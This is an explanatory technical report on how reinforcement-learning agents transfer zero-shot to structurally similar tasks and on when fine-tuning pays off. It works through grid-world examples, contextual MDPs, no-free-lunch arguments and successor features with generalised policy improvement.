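# How reinforcement-learning agents generalise to unseen but structurally similar tasks: zero-shot transfer and the cost of fine-tuning

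## Reinforcement-learning agents and the problem of new tasks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action that changes its surroundings and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. Agents trained this way can play Atari games better than people do and use a robot arm to slot a flower stem into a wine bottle.

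An agent trained on one task, or on a collection of tasks, often meets a new but similar one, such as moving a different object with the same arm or finding a different exit from the same maze. Its users can either run it unchanged (zero-shot transfer) or let it keep learning on the new task (fine-tuning). Zero-shot transfer requires no practice on the new task, but the agent may fail. Fine-tuning requires practice, which on a physical machine takes time and money and sometimes causes damage.

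### A task as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The definitions here follow the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018).

In a four-by-four grid, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner and the goal is the top-right corner. The state is the square the agent stands on, and the actions are north, south, east and west. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In this grid every probability is 1 or 0, because a move always works unless the edge blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is. The reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for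 any other move. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

An environment step is one action and its outcome. An episode is a run of steps from start to finish. Here an episode ends when the agent enters the goal or after 20 steps, whichever comes first, and the agent then returns to its corner.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is what the policy earns over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

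$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The shortest route across the grid takes six steps, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it earns $0.9^5$, about 0.59. A ten-step route earns $0.9^9$, about 0.39. Without discounting, both routes would earn 1, and the return would not favour the shorter one.

The last piece is the action-value function $q_\pi(s,a)$, which gives the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Under the best policy in this grid, a move that leaves the agent $d$ steps from the goal has an action value, or Q-value, of $0.9^d$. In the starting corner, moving north or east leaves the agent five steps away, for a Q-value of 0.59, while moving south or west hits the wall and leaves it six steps away, for a Q-value of 0.53. An agent that has the right Q-values only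 needs to choose the action with the largest one.

A Q-value is always defined for a particular policy. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid, and any move out of one special square earns a reward of 10. Under a policy of random moves, that square has a value of only 8.8, because leaving it puts the agent near the bottom edge, where it often bumps into the wall and loses 1 each time.

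An agent that does not know the rules at first has to estimate Q from experience. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a table with an entry for each state and action. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves the entry for that step part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move. If the agent repeats this enough times and still tries every move occasionally, the estimates converge to the correct values.

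### Moving the goal

Moving the goal to the bottom-right corner changes only the reward and the square where an episode ends. The moves work as before. The best route is then three steps east, for a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

If the owner runs the old agent unchanged, the result depends on which route it learned in training. The 20 shortest routes to the old goal all earn the same return of 0.59, so training returns could not have shown which one an agent had learned. An agent that learned to go north first climbs the left edge, crosses the top row to the old goal square and gets nothing. It then hovers around that corner until the episode ends, for a return of 0. An agent that learned to go east first walks along the bottom row into the new goal and, by luck, earns the best possible return of 0.81.

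Neither agent could have known that the goal had moved, because each observes only its own square. A designer can fix this by adding the goal's position to what the agent observes and training it on many goals. Any of the fifteen squares other than the start can be the goal. The designer might use twelve of them as training tasks and hold out the other three. The agent's return on each held-out task measures zero-shot transfer only until the agent trains on that task. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a family of tasks as a contextual MDP. Here, the context is the goal square.

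Fine-tuning continues training from the old agent's Q-table. No square in this grid is equally far from both goals, so every Q-value in the table is now wrong. However, moving east is still better than moving west in every square, and only the preference for north over south has to be reversed. The agent can't separate what still holds from what has changed, because each Q-value combines the layout of the grid with the position of the goal.

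So the agent that goes north first begins by unlearning old values. Suppose each update moves an entry halfway to its target. On the first visit to the old goal, the value of the final move east drops from 1 to 0.5. The next time the agent stands on the square before it, the highest-valued move is north into the wall, because that entry is still 0.9. The agent has to correct many outdated values like this one, and a fresh agent with an empty table might well find the new goal sooner. Fine-tuning is often much better than starting over, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

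Researchers define "zero-shot" slightly differently. Kirk and colleagues rule out any training on the test tasks and any data from them beforehand, but they allow a policy with memory to adapt within a single episode. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that differ only in their reward function, which the agent receives after training. They forbid fine-tuning, planning and any substantial computation once the agent has the reward function. In the grid, an agent that had stored the transition function could work out the route to the new corner without taking a step, but Di Ventura and colleagues would exclude this as planning. Both definitions rule out further training on the new task, and the rest of this report uses "zero-shot" in that sense.

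### How the question arose

For years, researchers mostly tested agents in the same environments they had been trained in, which in supervised learning would count as testing on the training data. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the field's main benchmarks, including the Atari games, followed this practice. They cited studies in which policies performed badly after slight changes to the environment, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting conditions changed.

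Deep reinforcement-learning agents remain brittle when their tasks change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited the memory of running Atari games to produce variants, most of them easier than the originals. In one variant of Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a busy road, the cars stand still. The agents had trained for 200 million frames (50 million environment steps, at four frames per action). IMPALA, the best of the standard deep-learning agents, still lost more than half its performance on the variants in 10 of the 15 games compared. Human players, after 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original game, did better on the variant in 13 of the 15.

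The title of that paper is stronger than the experiment supports. The networks were fairly small, each was trained on a single game, and IMPALA's average score over a wider set of variants was still above the expert human score. The variants also change a game's rules or appearance but mostly leave its goal the same. The experiment does show that an agent can score very high on a training task and still fail on an easier version of it.

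### What each option costs in practice

A simulator can run many copies of a game at once, so 50 million steps is an ordinary amount of training. A robot arm that acts ten times a second would need 58 days of uninterrupted motion to take that many steps. This is the main reason researchers care about zero-shot transfer, and why people who fine-tune robots work so hard to use fewer steps.

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) combines zero-shot transfer and fine-tuning in one procedure. It starts with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and has already learned from a broad collection of demonstrations. The researchers first test the model on the new task without further training. If it does too badly, people demonstrate the task by remote control, and the model learns to imitate them until it succeeds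 at least about 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning then runs for 8,000 to 20,000 environment steps. Across eight tasks, this took 19.1 minutes of robot data on average, and successes rose from 20.5 to 30 out of 30.

The result is striking, but the 20.5 is the score after imitation, so the improvement is not the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned performance. The 19 minutes exclude the demonstrations and the work of the people who reset the scene between episodes. A human operator also took over when the robot went wrong. Thirty successes in 30 trials on one task are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten.

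Other methods need longer. *VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.8 minutes per task for its own method and cites an earlier one that took 12.1 hours of robot time per task. The robots and tasks differ, so these figures give a rough range but can't be used to rank the methods. A fair count would also include the original training, which makes most comparisons difficult.

Some groups try to replace practice on the real robot with practice in a learned model. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a stretch, trained a video model on the recordings to predict the results of the robot's actions, and then fine-tuned its policy inside that model. Success rates on the real robot rose by up to 65%. The method still needs a real robot to collect the play data, but in principle the same recordings can be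 used for many later tasks.

*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) gives the usual reason for fine-tuning, which is that policies transferred zero-shot to robots that both drive around and handle objects keep falling short in deployment. Agents that will be fine-tuned still need some zero-shot ability, however. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that will keep learning after deployment must perform reasonably well from the start to be safe to deploy.

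Their other argument for zero-shot transfer is that in high-stakes settings somebody has to verify or audit a model before it is used, which is expensive, and each later update may mean doing it again. Regulators have started to address this. In the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but exempts changes that the provider set out in advance for a system that continues to learn. This wording predates the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) similarly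 lets makers of medical devices submit a plan of future changes for a single review, then carry them out without a new submission for each.

Both exemptions help a developer who can describe the update beforehand, but they help much less when an agent has to fine-tune on a task nobody foresaw. Zero-shot transfer would be most useful for such tasks, but it is probably also hardest to achieve on them.

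So it matters a good deal how far zero-shot transfer can go. What must two tasks share for an agent to transfer anything it learned from one to the other? Can an agent store the layout of the grid separately from the position of the goal, so that it needs no further training for a new goal? When does fine-tuning save training steps overall, counting the earlier training? If an agent scores well on a task it has never seen, how can anyone tell whether it learned the intended goal or succeeded only because it happened to go east first?

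## What it means for an unseen task to share structure with the training tasks

One policy could work for both goals in the grid only because the walls and the moves stayed the same. Researchers use the contextual MDP to specify which parts of a task may change and which must stay the same.

### The contextual MDP and zero-shot policy transfer

A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs indexed by a variable $c$, called the context. In the version Kirk and colleagues use, the full state is a pair $(s, c)$. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context from a distribution $p(c)$ and then a starting state from $p(s \mid c)$. Actions can change $s$ but not $c$, so the context stays fixed throughout the episode. The rewards, transitions, starting states and observations may all depend on the context, and only the set of actions is common to every task. The agent receives an observation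 $\phi(s, c)$, which may or may not reveal the context.

Zero-shot policy transfer is a problem posed on such a family. The designer chooses a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. The agent may take a fixed number of steps in the training tasks. It must then produce a policy $\pi$ with the highest possible average return on the test tasks:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[\, R(\pi, c) \,\right]$$

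Here $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in the task with context $c$, and $p_{\text{test}}$ is $p(c)$ restricted to the test contexts. In the grid, the training contexts are the twelve training goals and the test contexts are the three held-out ones. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, require that the two sets share no contexts. Kirk and colleagues allow an overlap, as in the Procgen video games, where agents usually train on 200 generated levels and are tested on the full range.

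The definition of a contextual MDP does not require its contexts to resemble each other, so any shared structure has to come from a further assumption. For example, a single contextual MDP could include both chess and helicopter control, as long as both used the same set of actions.

### Four changes to one grid

Suppose the agent that learned to go north first has learned correct Q-values for every square from training on its one context.

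Moving the goal to the bottom-right corner changes the reward function, and the agent earns 0, as before.

Moving the start changes only the distribution of starting states. From the bottom-right corner, the agent walks three squares north and earns 0.81, the best possible return, because it already has the right Q-values there.

The dynamics change if the floor turns to ice and each move carries the agent two squares, or as far as the wall. The agent now reaches its goal in four moves and earns $0.9^3$, about 0.73. This is again the best possible return, so its policy is still optimal even though its Q-values are wrong. If the new dynamics swapped the north and south controls instead, the agent would push against the bottom wall for all 20 steps and earn 0.

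Painting the floor blue changes only the observations. It does not affect an agent whose input is its coordinates. An agent that works from camera images now receives images that did not occur in training, and its return depends on whether its network learned to ignore the colour of the floor, so it can fail here even if it copes with new physics.

It also matters whether the agent can detect the context. It has to be shown a new goal, but it can detect ice for itself because its first move takes it two squares. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies agents in this position. Friction or gravity varies while the reward function stays the same, and the agent sees neither the context nor the full state. *Before We Adapt* (2026) separates physical from behavioural context, and varies the physical context and the form of the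 observations to find out which limits zero-shot reuse.

### Kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of unseen task is a new draw from the same distribution as the training contexts. When a random seed generates each task, this is almost the only kind a designer can test, because a new seed does not lie between or beyond the training seeds in any useful sense.

Measurable contexts allow finer distinctions between unseen tasks. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulation with adjustable friction and gravity. In some training tasks friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the others gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because it lies between values the agent trained on. A test with friction 0.2 is extrapolation. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, which they call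 combinatorial interpolation. It is harder than it looks, because the agent has never seen friction and gravity vary together, so it has no evidence about how their effects combine.

They also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as a point outside the training set but inside its convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training contexts. In this example, the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity sum to at least 1.5. The point with both at 0.5 lies outside the hull, so it is a new combination under the other definition but extrapolation under this one. A claim that an agent "interpolates" is therefore hard to judge without a list of the contexts it trained on.

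Some contexts have no scale. If the context is the object to fetch, for example, a kettle isn't between a mug and a spoon. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along a scale to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve unordered categories, then extrapolation along a scale, and finally a category that never appeared in training. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle entirely unseen values correctly unless the designer builds in some prior knowledge. Their ordering is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In the icy floor example, going from moves of one square to moves of two was an extrapolation, yet the old policy was still the best one.

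### Variations and new tasks

So far, the context has determined what counts as a "task", but some robotics researchers consider this definition too broad. James, Ma and colleagues (2019) built *RLBench*, a benchmark of 100 hand-designed tasks for a simulated arm, and divided each task into variations. For example, stacking blocks is a task, and stacking blocks of another colour is a variation. They criticise earlier work for treating "put a peach in a red bowl" and "put an apple in a green bowl" as separate tasks.

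Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, make the same complaint about meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly. Much of that field tested agents by having them run backward instead of forward, or run on a surface with different friction. Mandi and colleagues call these variations, whereas an agent that has learned to lift cups and must now push buttons faces a new task.

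Mandi and colleagues distinguish variations of a training task from new tasks because, they argue, variations are easier, so a benchmark made only of variations overstates how well methods generalise. Researchers in image recognition test on classes of object that the system has never seen. Mandi and colleagues suspected that this difference explained why elaborate meta-learning methods still seemed to beat plain fine-tuning in reinforcement learning but no longer did in vision, and they ran experiments to test this.

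No clear line separates a new task from a variation of an old one. James and colleagues acknowledge that picking up an apple and picking up a banana could be two tasks or one task of picking up X. Mandi and colleagues propose a formal criterion that no two tasks may share a state-action pair, so a single observation shows the agent which task it is in. But this measures how easily an agent can tell two tasks apart, not how much the skills differ. For an agent that works from images, changing the floor to blue would create a new task even though every correct action stays the same. Running backward would not count as a new task, although it may need quite different leg movements. The distinction helps guard against inflated claims, but a list of what changed (the object, the goal, the movement required) is more informative than either label.

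### Families built by a rule

A designer can also avoid the argument by building the relation between tasks into the family. In an inductive task family, a fixed rule turns each task into the next. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use such families to test agents, and define them for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. The base task consists of a set of goal states $G_0$, a distribution of starting states $\eta_0$ and a set of unsafe states $X_u$. Two update functions generate the rest:

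$$\mathcal{T}_{i+1} = \big(\text{update\_goal}(G_i),\ \text{update\_init}(\eta_i),\ X_u\big)$$

In one example, a car has to drive to a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each update moves the start and the goal one unit to the left but leaves the obstacle in place, so the car meets it at a different point in each drive and has to steer differently. If the first drive runs from position 10 to position 14, the fourth runs from 7 to 11. If the obstacle moved too, every task would be the same drive in a different place.

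If tasks follow a rule, their policies may follow one too. In *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2024), Subramanian, Roy and colleagues learned a function $\Omega$ that turns the policy for one task into the policy for the next, $\pi_{i+1} = \Omega(\pi_i)$. They trained a simulated arm to move the top four blocks of an eight-block tower onto a new pile, then used $\Omega$ to produce policies for the bottom four.

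The idea that small changes in a task require only small changes in the policy is a hypothesis, and it can fail. In one example, an agent must pass through one of two regions on its way to a goal, and its starting point shifts slightly to the right with each task. In tasks 0 to 4 it has to use the first region, and from task 5 onward it has to use the second. The policy therefore changes abruptly at task 5, even though the tasks change gradually. One remedy is to split the journey into legs and learn a separate rule for each.

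The tower requires extrapolation, because the unseen blocks lie beyond the last training task. A follow-up paper, *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026), always includes the first and last tasks of the family in training, so every unseen task lies between two training tasks. Both papers describe their results as inductive generalisation, but the 2026 version of the problem is probably much easier.

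### Reachable and unreachable test states

Test tasks also differ in whether the agent could have reached them during training. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training tasks has a non-zero probability of leading to it, and they call a test task reachable if its starting state is reachable.

In the grid, a start in the bottom-right corner is reachable because the agent can walk there while training. The blue floor is unreachable because no action changes the floor's colour. A new goal is also unreachable if the observation shows where the goal is. Weltevrede and colleagues point out in their later paper that when each observation contains everything that affects the rewards and transitions, any change of context amounts to a new starting observation. For example, a task with a new goal is an episode whose first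 observation shows the goal in a different place.

A policy that is optimal in every reachable state will solve every reachable test task. A lookup table could do this, and Weltevrede and colleagues concede that "generalisation" may not be the best word for it. On unreachable tasks, the same policy can be arbitrarily bad, even when those tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. For example, if the designer holds out three of fifteen goal squares at random, no action in training could have produced the tasks with those goals.

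Exploring the reachable states can still help with the unreachable ones. *Explore-Go* demonstrates this on a cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the end of one arm and must get to the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour. Along the shortest routes the colour perfectly predicts the correct action, and an agent that trained mainly on those routes failed when the background had a new colour. A second agent wandered for a random number of steps at the start of each episode. Since the ends of neighbouring arms are connected, it met every arm in every colour, so the colour no longer predicted the correct action, and the agent transferred to new colours.

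The agent was right to ignore the background colour only because it was irrelevant. If a new background had meant that the controls were reversed, ignoring it would have been a mistake, and the agent could not have learned this from training.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

That problem is general. The argument that no method transfers without assumptions has four premises:

1. A training method turns training experience into a policy, and the policy determines what the agent does in each test task.
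2. Many different families of tasks fit the same training experience equally well and differ only in their test tasks.
3. Whatever the policy does in the test tasks, some of these families reward it and others don't.
4. Nothing the agent observes before it has to act shows which family it is in.

So no method does well on every family of tasks that fits its training experience. When a method transfers, it is because its inductive bias (its built-in preferences) happens to suit the family it is tested on.

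In some families of tasks, training doesn't help an agent with unseen tasks. Suppose each task is a numbered room with two doors, one with a reward of 1 and the other with no reward, and the episode ends when the agent opens either. Before training, a separate coin toss for each room decides which door has the reward. An agent trains on rooms 1 to 100 until it gets every one right, and then enters rooms 101, 102 and 103. The three coin tosses for these rooms have eight possible outcomes. Whichever doors the agent picks, it gets all three right in one outcome, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one. Its average return is 0.5 per room, the same as for opening doors at random, and training on more rooms wouldn't raise it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do the same count for predicting on which of three mornings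 the oatmeal will be tasty.

The rooms look alike and allow the same actions, so these similarities do not guarantee transfer. The fourth premise also matters, because if the agent could try the second door after the first one failed, a policy with memory would collect the reward in every room and still count as zero-shot.

Some people go much further and conclude that all learning methods are equally good on average, so none deserves preference. This conclusion needs a fifth premise, that every possible family is equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that nobody has given a good reason for this premise, and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If it were true, earlier tasks would give no information about later ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption misguided for any real situation, and argues that it is enough for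 a learner to believe the world has some structure and to prefer simple explanations.

The weaker conclusion still holds despite these objections. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) states it for yes-or-no prediction, where every learner fails on some distribution. Kirk and colleagues conclude from this that, in reinforcement learning, a change that improves generalisation in some settings may harm it in others. They ask researchers to say openly which bias they are adding.

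### Structure that makes transfer possible

With one added assumption, the agent can work out rooms it has not visited. Suppose each room has one of ten wall colours and one of ten floor patterns, making 100 rooms. If every room still has its own coin toss, the agent has to visit all 100. Now suppose that only one of the two features decides which door gives the reward, though the agent doesn't know which feature. Twenty rooms are then enough to work out the other eighty, if colour 1 appears with patterns 1 and 2, colour 2 with patterns 2 and 3, and so on round to colour 10 with patterns 10 and 1. If each colour had appeared with only one pattern, the agent could not have told which feature mattered, much like the first agent in the cross-shaped grid.

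This is a simple case of a factored MDP. The state consists of separate variables, and the next value of each depends on only a few of the current ones:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i p\big(s'_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(s'_i),\, a\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(s'_i)$ stands for the variables that influence variable $i$. The reward similarly splits into a sum of terms for the separate variables. An agent that has learned each piece can handle new combinations.

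A block MDP is defined by a different assumption: many possible observations come from a few hidden states, and each observation belongs to only one state. For example, a thousand photographs of a room in different light might all belong to the state in which the left door gives the reward. An agent that can match a new photograph to its hidden state can reuse what it already knows. Block structure isn't enough by itself, because the agent also needs a way to recognise the hidden state from observations it has never seen. The coin-toss rooms already form a block MDP, with the room number as the observation and two hidden states, one for each door that could give the reward, but a network can't learn to recognise the state of a new room from an arbitrary number. It might well learn to do so if a lamp hung over the rewarded door.

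For physical quantities such as friction, smoothness is often a more natural assumption. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, train in a single context $c_0$ and assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the context, at rates available to the agent. The agent can then estimate what would have happened under slightly different friction. They prove that, for a sufficiently small discount factor, the error in the resulting Q-values is at most proportional to $\lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$, so halving the distance between the new context $c$ and $c_0$ cuts the bound to a quarter. The method requires fairly good knowledge of the equations of motion beforehand.

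Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, show why numerical closeness of rewards and transitions doesn't work as a general definition of shared structure. If two tasks differ by at most $\xi_r$ in any reward and $\xi_{tr}$ in any transition distribution, and no run can earn more than 1 in total, then a policy's undiscounted return over $H$ steps differs between them by at most $H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$. With 20 steps, identical transitions and reward differences of at most 0.001, the bound is 0.02, and transfer is trivial. Moving the goal in the grid changes some rewards by 1, which raises the bound to 20. That bound is useless when no return exceeds 1, so the two grids are very far apart by this measure even though they have the same layout.

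Tasks can also be very similar and still be hard to generalise across. Malik and colleagues construct families in which the transitions are identical, the rewards differ by only about $1/H$, where $H$ is the episode length, each task is easy to solve alone, and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to find a policy that does reasonably well across such a family still grows exponentially with $H$. They built these families to be hard, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary ones are. They also prove that efficient generalisation is possible if one policy is close to optimal from every state, at least when the tasks share deterministic transitions.

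The grid with a moving goal doesn't meet that condition. From a square halfway up the right-hand edge, the best move is north for one goal and south for the other. The tasks share a layout, but no single policy is best for all of them, so to reuse what it learned, an agent must store its knowledge of the layout in a form that doesn't depend on the goal.

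## Reusing known behaviours for a new reward with successor features

An agent can store its knowledge of the layout separately from the goal by recording which states its policy leads to. In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) described each state by the states that follow it and called this the successor representation. It depends on where each move leads and on the policy, but not on the reward, so it remains correct when only the reward changes.

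### Counting future visits

For a policy $\pi$, the successor representation gives the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^\pi(s, s^+) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{S_{t+1} = s^+\} \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the agent enters $s^+$ on that step and 0 otherwise. The count starts with the next state, which is simpler here because the agent receives a reward for entering a square. Many papers start with the current state instead.

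For the agent that goes north first in the four-by-four grid, the entries for the six squares on its route are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59, and the entry for every other square is 0. To value the policy, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward for entering that square and adds up the results:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s^+} M^\pi(s, s^+)\, r(s^+)$$

This gives the same returns as before for the top-right and bottom-right goals (0.59 and 0), and 0.81 for a goal in the top-left corner, the third square on the route. The agent can calculate all three without taking a step.

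A value of 0 shows only that the agent's old policy fails. To find something better, the agent can compare first moves, assuming that it follows the old policy afterwards. This works in the two squares next to the new goal, where one move enters it. From the starting corner, however, all four first moves are worth 0, because the old policy then takes the agent to the top row whichever move it made first. To do better from there, the agent needs more than one policy to choose from.

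### From squares to features

Counting visits to individual states is impractical for an agent that works from camera images, since it hardly ever receives the same image twice. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count events instead. A feature vector $\phi(s, a, s')$ holds $d$ numbers that describe one step, such as whether the agent picked up an apple. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

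$$r(s, a, s') = \phi(s, a, s') \cdot w$$

The weights $w$ define the task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes and sells goods. The production line is stable while the prices of the goods fluctuate, and $w$ is the price list.

Since $w$ is the same on every step, it comes out of the expected sum:

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_1 \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_2 \cdot w + \dots \mid s, a\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_{t+1} \;\middle|\; s, a\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

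Here $\phi_t$ is the feature vector of the $t$-th step. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. With one feature per square, they equal the visit counts.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path reaches an apple on the third step, the right path reaches a pear on the second, and either fruit ends the episode. The features count apples and pears, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going left has successor features $(0.81, 0)$ and going right has $(0, 0.9)$. If the reward is 1 for an apple and 0.8 for a pear, then $w = (1, 0.8)$, left is worth 0.81 and right is worth 0.72, so the agent goes left. If the reward for a pear rises above 0.9, the agent should go right. It needs only the new reward to work this out, because the successor features of each path stay the same.

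Successor features satisfy the same kind of recursion as ordinary values, with the features in place of the reward:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

On the left path, the last step has successor features $(1, 0)$, the step before it $(0.9, 0)$ and the first step $(0.81, 0)$. An agent can therefore learn $\psi$ using the usual reinforcement-learning methods, with one update for each feature. It can also learn about one policy from steps it took while following another.

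The agent still needs $w$. If nobody tells it the prices, it can fit them by least squares to a set of $n$ steps whose rewards it knows:

$$w = \arg\min_{w'} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(r_k - \phi_k \cdot w'\right)^2$$

One apple with a reward of 1 and one pear with a reward of 0.8 are enough to determine both weights. Fitting them is ordinary regression and far easier than learning a policy, but someone has to supply the rewards, and a fair comparison with fine-tuning has to account for that.

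### Generalised policy improvement

Once it has $w$, an agent with several stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ can value all of them on the new task. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state:

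$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

This is because the agent could always pick the stored policy that is best from its current state and follow it to the end. It switches to another action or stored policy only when the value of doing so is at least as high, so switching cannot make it worse off.

The agent often does better than any of its stored policies. For example, an agent in a room full of televisions and balls might have one policy for collecting each, and a new task might reward collecting both. The agent can go to the closest object, pick it up and choose again, collecting more than it would with either policy alone. If one stored policy is best in every state, the rule reduces to ordinary policy improvement, which adjusts a single policy using that policy's own values.

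### A route that no stored policy takes

The guarantee is relative only to the agent's stored behaviours, which can be far from the best possible behaviour. Suppose the fork also has a middle path, and both fruits now give a reward of 1. On this path the agent can pick up an apple on step 4 without ending the episode, then a pear on step 5, for a return of $0.9^3 + 0.9^4 = 1.3851$. It can also leave right after the apple, or take a bypass that misses the apple and reaches the pear on step 4.

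The agent has stored two policies, one from a task that rewarded only apples and one from a task that rewarded only pears. On the middle path, the apple policy picks up the apple and leaves, so its successor features are $(0.729, 0)$. The pear policy takes the bypass, which gives $(0, 0.729)$. With $w = (1, 1)$, the middle path is worth 0.729 under either policy, compared with 0.81 for left and 0.9 for right. The agent therefore goes right and earns 0.9, about 65% of the best possible return.

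The agent makes this mistake because it values each first move as though it would then follow a single stored policy to the end. At the fork, neither policy's successor features contain both fruits. If the agent had already picked up the middle apple, it would go on to the pear, because the pear policy does that from that position.

Transfer also depends partly on luck. In a task that rewards only apples, the agent gets the same return whether it leaves after the apple or wanders on. If the apple policy had wandered on to the pear, its successor features would have been $(0.729, 0.6561)$ and the agent would have chosen the middle path. As with the two routes to the old goal in the grid, you can't tell from training returns which policy will transfer.

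Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) describe a similar failure in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*. A traveller arrives in a city knowing the best café, which serves no food, and the best restaurant, which serves no decent coffee. Other places offer both, but finding them takes time, which slightly reduces the reward. After a search, either known policy would still send the traveller to the same café or restaurant, so searching would only lower the reward. Generalised policy improvement over these two policies therefore never searches. It was suboptimal on most of the 50 test preferences, even with the exact successor features.

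### How much the agent can lose

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, bound the gap between the agent's policy and the best one:

$$\|Q^* - Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\min_j \|r_i - r_j\|_\infty}_{\text{no close stored policy}} + \underbrace{\|r - r_i\|_\infty}_{\text{reward outside the span}} + \underbrace{\epsilon}_{\text{imperfect learning}}\Big)$$

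The new task has reward $r$, and $r_i$ is the closest reward that the features can express as a weighted sum. The agent has stored optimal policies for the rewards $r_j$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in its estimates of those policies' values under $r_i$. The double bars denote the largest difference over all states and actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the factor in front is 20.

In the middle path example, no stored policy was learned for a reward close to the new one. The features express the new reward exactly and the successor features are correct, but the new reward differs from each old reward by 1 on some step, so the bound on the agent's loss is 20. This bound is very loose, since the agent lost 0.4851 and no return in the task exceeds 1.3851.

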